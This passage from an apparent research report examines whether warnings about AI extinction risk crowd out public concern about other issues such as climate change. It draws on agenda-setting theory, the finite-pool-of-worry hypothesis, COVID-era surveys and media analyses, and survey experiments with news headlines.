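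*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with much more data, using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. It found that issues mainly competed, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over time. Issues tied to material values, such as economic security, were more likely to compete, while those tied to postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to gain attention together. AI does not fit neatly into either group, because job loss is a material concern and privacy arguably is not.

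### More room, or faster turnover?

In 1995, McCombs and Zhu examined whether the large rise in Americans' education after the 1950s had enabled the public to keep more problems in mind. Using four decades of answers to the survey question about the country's most important problem, they measured capacity (the number of issues on the public agenda at one time), diversity (how evenly people spread their attention across those issues), and volatility (how quickly issues come and go). They reported that diversity and volatility had grown but capacity had not. Education seemed to have brought more issues to the public's attention without increasing the number it could hold at once, so each issue stayed on the agenda for less time.

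The difference between capacity and diversity is easy to miss. Suppose half the public names the economy and the rest divides equally among ten other issues. The agenda contains 11 issues, but it is nowhere near as diverse as one in which 11 issues have equal shares. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda*, express this with an effective number of issues, the number of equally popular issues that would divide attention to the same degree. If $p_i$ is the share of attention that issue $i$ receives, it is

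$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the example, the effective number is about 6.3. If the economy's share shrank and the other ten grew, the effective number would rise towards 11 even though the public's total attention stayed the same. A small cause could gain attention from this greater diversity, but that attention would come from the economy.

The claim about faster turnover has held up less well. Camargo and colleagues report that when Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick updated the analysis, they again found greater diversity but little change in volatility. They also criticised McCombs and Zhu for measuring volatility with a method from medical research that estimates how long patients survive after a diagnosis. Unlike a patient who has died, an issue can drop out of the polls for a year and then return. Such an issue hasn't been lastingly displaced, which is a reason not to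 read a single bad year for climate coverage as a permanent loss.

Meirick and Edy (2019), in *Consensus without focus*, argue that news coverage can broaden the public agenda instead of narrowing it, by leading people to share concerns about problems they have never experienced. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, since nobody has experienced it. But people can list more concerns without being more concerned in total, and a ranking of concerns cannot measure the total.

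### Is there a limit on worry?

The idea of a finite pool of worry grew out of work on how people cope with losses. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people draw on limited emotional and social resources to absorb bad events, and that these resources recover with time. This would explain why most people would rather not receive two pieces of bad news on the same day. Elke Weber, who studies decisions about environmental risk, later applied the idea to worry about climate change. If people can only worry so much, concern about an urgent threat, such as an economic crisis, is likely to displace concern about a distant one.

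The early evidence for this influential hypothesis was thin. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes an experiment, published by James Hansen and colleagues in 2004, in which some farmers saw a forecast of a very dry spring and others saw climate information from past seasons. Farmers who saw the forecast were more worried about the climate and less worried about other risks, such as political uncertainty. The experiment included only 14 farmers, so one or two unusually anxious people could have changed the result.

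A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how large the pool is. A limit on worry has no effect on people well below it. If a warning about AI frightens someone and her worry about pandemics stays the same, a defender of the hypothesis can say that she had not yet reached her limit. Without a separate measure of how close people are to the limit, almost any result is compatible with the hypothesis. For this reason, the COVID-era surveys by Sisco and colleagues, in which attention to climate change fell but worry did not, challenge the hypothesis but do not refute it.

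Affect generalisation, the rival hypothesis, goes back to a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. They had people read a short newspaper-style account of a tragic death and then estimate how often various causes of death occur. People who read the account gave higher estimates, even though it contained no useful information about those frequencies. The effect was about as strong for unrelated causes as for causes similar to the one in the story, though Johnson and Tversky had expected it to be strongest for similar ones. A happy story lowered estimates for all causes. Readers seemed to be using their general mood as evidence about danger.

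This experiment did not quite find that worry spreads to similar threats, which is how people often describe affect generalisation. If mood is the mechanism, a frightening article about AI should raise concern about pandemics roughly as much as concern about deepfakes. Any extra effect on deepfakes would have to come from reasoning. For example, learning that companies cannot reliably control their most advanced models gives someone a reason to distrust those companies' other products, but no reason to worry more about viruses.

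The two hypotheses make opposite predictions only when a warning frightens people. If it doesn't, neither gives a reason to expect other worries to change. If it does, the finite pool hypothesis predicts that other worries shrink, starting with the distant ones and mostly among people who are already anxious, whereas affect generalisation predicts that other worries grow. Both effects should be strongest soon after the warning, because moods pass and emotional resources recover. This might not hold for a campaign that frightened people every week for years, because their emotional resources would have little time to recover.

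### How governments make room

The theories so far mostly take capacity as given. *The Politics of Information*, by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (2012), explains how a government can enlarge it. The book also starts from scarcity, since attending to some problems means neglecting others. Neglected problems get worse until politicians can no longer ignore them, and then policy catches up in a sudden burst. During the burst, the displacement rate among issues that need the same politicians may be high. But the burst often creates an agency or programme whose staff keep working on the problem after the politicians have moved on. A government can therefore handle thousands of issues at once, even though no individual minister or senator can.

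Baumgartner and Jones argue that a legislature with many overlapping committees hears from more kinds of people, finds more problems, and usually acts on those it finds. If warnings about extinction led a legislature to create an AI committee, that committee would probably hear about fraud and job loss as well. Two AI risks that had competed for a week of hearings could then share the committee's permanent staff.

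Baumgartner and Jones measured the breadth of attention with the Policy Agendas Project, a database that sorts American government activity into 226 subtopics, such as inflation and unemployment. In 1947 Congress held 1,508 hearings on 143 of them. In 1952, during the Korean War, it held only 828 hearings on 102. In 1975 it held 1,809 hearings on 196 subtopics, nearly twice as many subtopics as in 1952.

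Part of this growth came from spreading attention more thinly. Congress covered 37% more subtopics in 1975 than in 1947 but held only 20% more hearings, so the average number of hearings per active subtopic fell from about 10.5 to 9.2. That is a small drop given that Congress covered 53 more subtopics, but some older subjects may have lost much more than the average. Counting subtopics also gives a subject with one hearing the same weight as a subject with fifty, although Baumgartner and Jones found a similar pattern when they counted only subtopics with at least two, five or ten hearings.

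This growth is hard to reconcile with Zhu's view that the public's capacity ultimately limits the whole system. McCombs and Zhu's polls begin in 1954, and over the next two decades Congress widened its agenda enormously while the public's capacity showed no comparable growth. Representatives worked on nearly 200 problems even though voters could name only a handful.

Jones, Theriault and Whyman, in *The Great Broadening* (2019), call this expansion the great broadening. They distinguish it from thickening, in which government passes more laws, and more complicated ones, on subjects it already deals with. Besides hearings, they examined bills, votes, laws, Supreme Court cases and other records. In the Policy Agenda podcast episode *The Great Broadening with Bryan Jones, Sean Theriault, and Michelle Whyman*, they said that hearings on proposed legislation covered more and more issues until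 the late 1970s and then fewer. Oversight hearings, in which Congress checks on existing programmes, expanded in the same way but did not contract, because the programmes were still there.

The contraction was large. Baumgartner and Jones found that laws touched about 150 subtopics in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the later 1990s the range had shrunk to roughly its mid-1950s size. The Supreme Court's range rose from about 35 subtopics in the late 1950s to between 45 and 50, then fell back to the mid-30s. So capacity can shrink as well as grow. A new cause that arrives during a contraction may face much tougher competition than one that arrived in 1965. Jones and his co-authors think the broadening helped provoke the conservative reaction that followed, and with it the polarisation of Congress.

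The strength of the competing-priority objection depends heavily on what caused the broadening. Jones, Theriault and Whyman give much of the credit to successive social movements. If they are right, campaigners can create some of the capacity they use, and a successful AI campaign need not take much attention or funding from other causes in the long run. But in his *Book Review* (2019) of their work, the political scientist Kyle Scott complains that they do not seriously consider alternatives. Democrats controlled the House for almost the whole period from 1940 to 1995, and stable leadership may have made it easier to get things done. In that case campaigners were lucky in their timing, and a divided legislature today might not expand its agenda for them. Jones did find a similar broadening in Denmark in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that the cause was not purely American, but two countries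 are too few to identify it.

Broadening also provides little evidence about money. A legislature can hold its first hearing on a subject without spending anything on it, and budget rules impose their own limits. The records also do not show how many hearings older subjects would have had without the new ones.

None of these scholars stated their theories as displacement rates, so the table converts them, assuming that AI warnings succeed in gaining attention or worry. A negative rate means that other risks gain attention or worry too.

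| Theory | Related risks, short run | Related risks, long run | Unrelated risks, short run | Unrelated risks, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Unclear | Low where agencies survive | Low, if interest was already fading | Low where agencies survive |
| Public arenas | High if they compete for one AI slot | Lower, possibly negative | Small for most, high for the weakest | Similar while capacity is fixed |
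| Zero-sum agenda setting | Positive, but negative if reporters link them | Same | Positive, largest for popular issues | Same |
| Finite pool of worry | Positive if the pool is full | Towards 0 as people recover | Positive, especially for distant threats | Towards 0 as people recover |
| Affect generalisation | Negative | Towards 0 as the mood passes | Negative | Towards 0 as the mood passes |
| Policy bursts and broadening | High if they need the same politicians | Negative if they share new institutions | Positive | Near 0 in an expansion, higher in a contraction |

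## Surveys and media records of what one crisis does to concern about another

COVID-19 gave researchers a natural experiment on these theories, because within a few weeks a new threat took over the news in almost every country. Several survey teams had asked people about climate change shortly before the pandemic, so they could ask the same people the same questions during it and compare the answers.

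### Climate worry during the pandemic

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, 1,858 of whom answered again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their views on how serious climate change was had hardly changed. Three of the four questions on this showed no significant difference, and on the fourth, about seriousness for "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and man-made. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. For the future of the United Kingdom, 42% chose climate change and 43% COVID-19.

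The 14-month gap between the surveys is a weakness. In that time Britain had school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and a new legal commitment to net-zero emissions. These could have raised concern by the winter, and the pandemic could then have lowered it to its original level. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because very few respondents had joined the protests, and the views of those who had heard about them changed no differently from those of other respondents. The survey questions also measured beliefs more than feelings, and people can still believe climate change is serious while worrying more about something else.

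*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) compared how worried 7,998 people in Norway said they were about climate change in January 2020, just before the virus reached the country, and in January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, among everyone who answered in each year, including those who took part only once. People born before 1980 accounted for the fall, and younger people showed no significant change.

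The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts a fall like this one, but it also predicts that the people most worried about the virus would lose the most worry about the climate, and they did not. Among the 2,065 respondents who also answered questions about infection, the correlation between worry that a relative would catch the virus and the change in climate worry was about 0.03, effectively zero.

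That result covers only fear of infection. Norwegians who were anxious about their jobs or their isolation might still have worried less about the climate. Norway also had few COVID deaths, and by January 2021 people may have grown numb to the subject. Most respondents were not very afraid of catching the virus, so they may not have reached the limit of how much they could worry.

Results from elsewhere in Europe are mixed. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), which used a long-running survey of German households, found that Germans became more concerned about health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate. Their climate concern may even have intensified for a while. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* (Verachtert, Stiers and Hooghe, 2022) reports on a survey of 634 parents in Belgium, conducted in the autumn of 2019 and again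 from June 2020. Only some measures of environmental concern fell, and they fell more steeply among parents who prioritized health or the economy.

The Belgian finding is weaker evidence for the finite pool than it seems because of how the survey measured priorities. Parents said whether they agreed that "our own health is more important than the climate/environment", but only in the second survey. Those who had become less concerned about the environment for any reason would have been more likely to agree, so the correlation is partly built into the question.

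Sisco and colleagues, who found that attention to climate change fell while worry about it did not, have the best evidence on individuals. Their poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes about 15,000 survey responses from people they followed between December 2019 and August 2020, and another 5,000 from a representative American sample. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. A one-off survey could show a link between the two worries even if each person had a fixed pool of worry, because anxious people report more worry about everything. A rise in both worries within one person is much harder to reconcile with a fixed pool, although a bad week at home could increase both without either affecting the other.

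Concern about other problems was less robust than concern about climate change. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix: Additional charts* (2026), the share of Americans who called illegal immigration a very big problem for the country fell from 43% to 28% between September 2019 and June 2020. The share fell from 66% to 57% for the affordability of health care and from 53% to 47% for the federal budget deficit. Fewer people were crossing borders in 2020, which may explain the drop for immigration. The drop for the deficit is harder to explain, because the government was borrowing heavily at the time. Gregersen and colleagues mention a similar case from Japan, where anxiety about nuclear accidents rose after the 2011 earthquake while anxiety about global warming, and even about food additives, fell.

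These falls are the best survey evidence for a finite pool, but people may just have changed their standard for what counts as "very big". A deficit looks smaller next to a pandemic, even to someone who is as worried about it as before. A finite pool may also exist, with climate change secure in it. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many British people's pool of worry during the 2010s. If so, a new threat would most reduce concern about causes that people have only recently begun to worry about.

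The kind of threat may matter as well. In an online survey of 434 American adults in February 2021, those who thought COVID-19 was a severe disease tended to be more concerned about climate change, while those who thought they were likely to catch it tended to be less concerned. This was a single small survey, but its results fit Hilgartner and Bosk's suggestion that people deal first with problems that affect them personally.

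### How much attention climate change lost

Climate change lost attention in 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread in the spring. It recovered briefly in the autumn, when the United States had record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again. The pandemic was still going on that autumn, so a dramatic enough event could still draw attention back to climate change.

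Most studies of this kind compare attention before and after the virus arrived. Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler (2021), in *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, went further and estimated how much climate coverage there would have been without the pandemic. They collected about 1.06 million articles from 34 Swiss news outlets between April 2019 and October 2020. They used the articles published up to the end of January 2020 to model the normal level and weekly rhythm of climate coverage, then forecast coverage for the remaining months. Actual coverage was 46% below the forecast, a loss of about 60 articles a day and 16,523 in total. The shortfall for climate tweets by Swiss users was 55%.

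These figures give a rough displacement rate for climate change. The outlets ran 174,407 articles that mentioned COVID-19, which works out to about 9.5 fewer climate articles for every 100 of these. On Twitter, the drop was fewer than five climate tweets for every 100 about the pandemic. If the outlets' total output stayed about the same, climate change had made up around 7% of coverage before the pandemic. Its coverage therefore fell by somewhat more than a proportional share, but about 90% of the displaced articles were on other subjects.

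The forecast probably overstates the loss. The model's training data covered only ten months of peak interest, which included Greta Thunberg's trip to the UN climate summit, a large demonstration in Bern and a national election in which climate was prominent. Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest would have faded after such a year even without the virus, and a model trained only on the peak can't account for that decline.

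A fixed total of attention also seems unlikely to explain the fall in climate tweets during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues collected nearly 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. Before March 2020, 0.145% contained the word "climate". From March to August the figure was 0.064%, a fall of 56%, while 1.5% contained "covid". If the pandemic had taken attention evenly from every subject, climate tweets would have fallen by about 1.5%. Many people wrote "lockdown" or "coronavirus" instead, but even if the share of tweets about the pandemic was ten times higher, an even loss would have been 15%.

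So people who tweeted about the climate must have been unusually ready to switch to the pandemic, or had less climate news to tweet about. Both seem likely, since someone who follows public affairs closely will follow a pandemic closely too, and lockdowns ended mass marches. If they had less climate news, the pandemic reduced attention to the climate by stopping the events that used to attract it, which a wave of warnings about AI would not do.

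Sisco and colleagues found that when COVID-19 got more attention in the news and on Twitter, climate change and terrorism got less, but the economy and unemployment got more. News about lockdowns almost had to include their effect on jobs. Climate campaigners also tried to link their subject to the pandemic, with little success. In 2020, 11% of Swiss climate tweets mentioned COVID-19, but only 0.5% of COVID-19 tweets mentioned the climate.

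### Do calmer tweets mean calmer people?

*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) seems to contradict the surveys. Smirnov and Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets mentioning climate change. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the yearly total fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Climate tweets also became less fearful and angry when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. This held after Smirnov and Hsieh controlled for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. They concluded that the pool of worry is finite.

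A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and used three word lists to detect emotion. It confirmed the pattern, but the relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. This weakening is roughly what one would expect if people's emotional resources recover with time, or if people simply got used to the virus.

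Tweets are an unreliable measure of worry because their average emotion depends on who is tweeting. Suppose activists write 60 fearful climate tweets a day and universities and newspapers write 40 neutral ones. If half of the activists' tweets switch to the pandemic when deaths rise, 30 fearful climate tweets and 40 neutral ones remain. The fearful share drops from 60% to 43%, although every activist is as frightened of climate change as before. Controlling for hurricanes or elections does not remove this problem. A researcher would have to follow the same accounts over time and look at what each one wrote about the climate.

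Twitter users are not typical of the public either, and a word list detects only the emotions that people put into words. Someone might also tactfully hold back an angry tweet about coal on a day when hundreds of people have died.

Even so, Smirnov and Hsieh may well have found something real that surveys miss. A survey question like "How worried are you about climate change?" makes respondents think about climate change, so it measures their worry after restoring the attention that the pandemic had taken away. A tweet shows what was already on someone's mind. The same person could spend much less time worrying about the climate in April 2020 than a year earlier and still give a pollster the same answer. The Norwegian, British and American surveys and the Twitter studies can therefore all be right.

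Whether support in polls or public activity matters more depends on what one wants from the public. A politician would have seen undiminished support for climate action in the polls, but would have thought that people had moved on if judging by letters, marches and social media.

### The 2008 recession

Before COVID-19, much of the evidence that one crisis drives out concern about another came from the recession that began in 2008. The timing certainly fits. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Climate change in the American Mind*, asked Americans how high a priority global warming should be for the president and Congress. In November 2008, 54% said high or very high. By January 2010 this had dropped to 38%, and in May 2011 it was 40%. The wording of the question changed between the first two surveys, though probably not enough to explain 16 points. (The question is about priority,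 though, not worry.)

Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change*, connected the fall to the economy. Rising local unemployment and a feeling of being at economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans are changing the climate. A limited pool of worry doesn't easily explain this denial, because someone who had run out of worry could stop thinking about the climate without deciding that scientists were wrong about it. A more natural explanation is that people who fear for their jobs don't want to believe in a problem whose solution might cost them more.

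A panel study challenges the economic explanation. It surveyed 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and again in 2011, and combined their answers with local employment and house-price records. If the recession had reduced concern about the climate, people whose own finances or local economies suffered most should have changed their views most. The study found little sign of this in either their belief in climate change or the priority they gave it. Declines in belief were instead associated with changes in the signals people got from politicians.

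Comparing the same people at two dates is better than comparing different people, because it removes lasting differences between places such as Detroit and San Francisco. But the panel was small and had lost many of its original members by 2011. It also compared badly hit places with less affected ones, so it could not detect a drop in concern that was the same everywhere. A national recession could cause such a drop, because even people with secure jobs hear bad economic news. The panel is therefore good evidence against the idea that personal hardship crowds out concern about the climate, but weaker evidence about whether a recession lowers concern generally.

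News coverage followed a similar course. The Conversation's *Cycle of silence* reports that British press coverage of climate change fell more than five-fold between 2007 and 2012. The main evening bulletins of the BBC and ITV gave the economy much more attention in 2014 than in 2007, while environmental issues had almost disappeared. Terrorism coverage had been fairly high since 2001, and British press coverage of climate change peaked during those years, so terrorism can't have been taking space that climate coverage needed.

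Longer records suggest that this happens repeatedly. The media scholar Monika Djerf-Pierre examined 30 years of television news and concluded, in a passage that Rauchfleisch and colleagues quote, that economic news and news of wars crowd out environmental stories "in times of crises". But on the main Swedish public news programme between 1961 and 2010, a surge of interest in one environmental problem tended to bring more coverage of others, presumably because editors who had just covered one found it easier to see another as news. This is good long-run evidence that related risks can gain attention together even in a medium with a fixed running time.

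If AI coverage follows the same pattern, stories about extinction should lead to more stories about deepfakes and at least slightly fewer about unrelated subjects. Climate change is somewhere in between, because AI's data centres use so much electricity that some stories cover both AI and climate change.

### Has AI taken concern from climate change?

The Swiss figures suggest roughly how much climate coverage AI could plausibly displace. At times the pandemic took up as much as 70% of Swiss news. If warnings about AI took up 7%, about the same share as climate change before the pandemic, and displaced climate stories at the same rate as COVID-19 did, climate would lose roughly a tenth of its coverage. That loss would matter to campaigners, but it is small compared with the usual swings in climate coverage. The rate could be higher for AI if the same science reporters cover both subjects,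 or lower because AI warnings, unlike the pandemic, don't prevent climate marches.

Worry connected with AI has grown. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported a Gallup poll in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup published the figures in mid-September 2026, so most of the rise must have come before that month's argument about extinction.

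Pew's figures for nine other national problems show that concern about them rose over roughly the same period. It should have fallen if worry about AI were using up a limited supply of concern shared among problems. The middle columns give the percentage of Americans who called each one a very big problem, and the last two give the change, in percentage points, among supporters of each party.

| Problem | February 2025 | April 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
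|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 25% | 36% | +4 | +18 |
| Parties' inability to work together | 56% | 64% | +12 | +5 |
| Federal budget deficit | 57% | 64% | −4 | +19 |
| Affordability of health care | 67% | 73% | −1 | +12 |
| Drug addiction | 51% | 55% | +8 | +2 |
| Inflation | 63% | 66% | −18 | +21 |
| Money in politics | 72% | 74% | +4 | +1 |
| Gun violence | 48% | 49% | +1 | −1 |
| Illegal immigration | 48% | 38% | −13 | −6 |

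Eight of the nine rose, though a point or two of the rise could be chance, and the average went from about 54% to 58%. People evidently had room for more concern. Some of the extra concern about unemployment may have come from AI, just as war news raised concern about the recession in Zhu's data from 1990. These results don't rule out a fall in concern about climate change in particular, but a critic who blames AI for such a fall would have to explain why AI reduced concern about climate change and not about health care, inflation or the deficit.

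The two right-hand columns suggest that the party in power has a much stronger influence. Party supporters seem to see a problem as bigger when the other party holds the White House. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats called inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 55% and 74%. The share of Democrats who called the deficit a very big problem rose from 35% to 66%. These shifts of 25 to 31 points are far larger than the falls of nine and six points in concern about health care and the deficit between September 2019 and June 2020.

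Simple before-and-after comparisons of climate concern since 2023 are nearly useless as evidence about AI's effect on that concern, because the president changed during the period, and so did what politicians of both parties were telling their supporters about the climate. In the panel study of the 2008 recession, such messages predicted changes in climate belief better than the economy did. A fair test would compare supporters of the same party who had heard a lot about AI with those who had heard little, and check whether the two groups' concern about the climate diverged.

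War is another rival explanation. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, though it calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. War's effect on environmental news may not last. The Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* temporarily gave less space to the environment in the first year of the war in Ukraine, and its environmental coverage later presented the energy crisis more often as an opportunity than as an obstacle.

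### The surge of September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose suddenly in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction. A sudden rise is easier to study because researchers can forecast climate coverage from the preceding months, as Rauchfleisch and colleagues did for the pandemic, and compare the forecast with what newspapers published.

Americans were also following a midterm election campaign and a war with Iran, so if climate coverage fell below a forecast based on the summer, the war or the campaign could be the cause rather than AI. Comparing newspapers that ran many AI stories with newspapers that ran few would help, since both had to cover the election and the war. If climate coverage fell further at the newspapers with more AI stories, AI would be the likelier cause.

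Social media data are a poor guide to which subjects lost attention. Hubinger's post had tens of millions of views, but view counts do not show what people would otherwise have read. Lists of trending topics are worse. A subject can grow in volume from one day to the next and still drop out of a country's top five because something else grew faster, as FREE Policy Briefs points out about data on the war in Ukraine. AI could therefore displace climate from such a list even on a day when people wrote more about climate than usual.

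Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported at the end of October that despite the surge, AI ranked behind voters' top three concerns, which were the economy, health care and the Iran war. Other causes were competing mainly with those three for voters' attention that autumn. AI might still have taken attention from lower-ranked causes, which are the easiest to displace according to the public arenas model. However, Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most of the issues, which suggests that respondents could rate many issues as important at once. If so, concern about AI could rise without reducing concern about anything else.

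Gallup also asks people to name the most important problem facing their country, and the answers look much more like a competition. The Associated Press' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reported 2025 results from more than 100 countries. About a third of Americans named politics and government. In Ireland, 57% named the economy or the cost of living, leaving 43% for everything else, including the climate and AI.

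The difference between age groups shows how misleading such answers can be. About a third of younger Americans named economic problems, compared with 13% of those aged 55 and over. Older people were about twice as likely as the young to name politics. But each person could give only one answer, so young people who named economic problems may have been just as worried about the state of their democracy. For the same reason, a fall in the number of people naming climate change in late 2026 would be weak evidence that they had stopped worrying about it.

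Small shares are also hard to measure. If 3% of people in a poll of 1,000 named climate change before the surge and 2% did afterwards, a newspaper could accurately report that the share had fallen by a third. But the difference would be only ten people, which chance alone could easily produce.

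## Experiments that expose people to one risk and measure concern about others

Unlike polls and newspaper archives, experiments can isolate the effect of a warning. If researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, any difference between readers and non-readers that is too large to be chance must come from the warning. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis this way, and other teams have run similar experiments on the pandemic, war and climate change.

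### Five headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments, each with different participants, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about existential risks should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

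In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this measure might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

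| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
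| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone, on average. Adjusted p-values are higher to allow for this.

### The result that points towards distraction

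Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, the largest change on any of the ten-point scales. Critics of the warnings would expect this drop, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

The fall in Study 2 did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. That is a better reason to dismiss it than its adjusted p-value of 0.051, which is barely different from 0.049. But other differences between the studies could matter. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated all of the statements. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is small and could easily be due to chance.

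Study 3 also limits how large any distraction effect could be. Its p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 points around each change on the ten-point scales, so a true fall of much more than 0.2 points in ratings of likelihood, impact or capability would be surprising. A null result from a small experiment could not have ruled out far larger effects.

The evidence that warnings raise concern about immediate harms is also weaker than it looks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the results show that existential headlines "clearly increase" such concern, but only the increase in Study 1 remains statistically significant after the adjustment. Anyone who dismisses the fall of 0.42 because of its adjusted p-value must also dismiss the other increases.

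The changes in capability ratings give a rough displacement rate if the ratings are treated as a resource. In Study 1, immediate harms gained 0.18 points while existential risk gained 0.28, a rate of −0.64. The two scales in Study 3 give −0.48 and −0.45. All three rates are negative, so they show no displacement, but capability is the measure whose validity Hoes and Gilardi doubted. Headlines about machines escaping human control make AI sound powerful, and a reader might conclude that it can also spread misinformation or take jobs, yet worry no more about either than before.

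The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. Its results section makes a weaker claim, that there is no consistent evidence that they systematically do so. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

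### Would people have thought of bias at all?

As in the pandemic surveys, the questions reminded people of problems they might have stopped thinking about because of the headlines. Asking "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" before mentioning any specific harm would have shown whether the headlines had that effect.

Participants could also give every risk a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi did ask them to rank outcomes by impact, and in Study 2 by likelihood as well, which is closer to the choice a committee makes when it has time for only one issue. But the article does not report the headlines' effect on those rankings or on whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, the closest measure of political action in the experiments.

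Hoes and Gilardi's article lists the "importance of other societal issues" among its 19 outcomes but gives no result for it. For climate and pandemic campaigners, this is the most important omission, because the published finding covers only competition between AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could check whether the headlines changed how important people considered other problems.

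People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of it. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, so the difference lay in how probable the risks seemed. Gilardi told the university that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but these ratings don't establish that, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it more than about deepfakes.

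The equal impact ratings are odd, since a catastrophic loss of control over AI ought to be far worse than biased decisions. The ten-point scale may have been too short to capture the difference, or people may have given lower impact ratings to events they did not believe would happen. Either would make the impact scale imprecise, and it is the only measure that showed any sign of distraction.

Reading five headlines once also differs greatly from following months of news. By 2024 many participants would already have heard about the risk of extinction from AI, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure. People have heard far more since September 2026, so a control group recruited now would already have been exposed. Repeated warnings might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing them.

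*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) examined a longer exposure. It asked the audience of a March 2026 book talk at Harvard University, before and after the event, how large they thought the existential risk from AI was and how much priority it deserved. The study cannot test the distraction hypothesis because it had no control group and focused on existential risk rather than on bias or job loss. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unusual.

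### Ordinary readers and committed campaigners

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, welcomed the Zurich results and said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In the posts that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces, he distinguishes distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks neither has happened, but the headline experiments can support him only on individual opinions.

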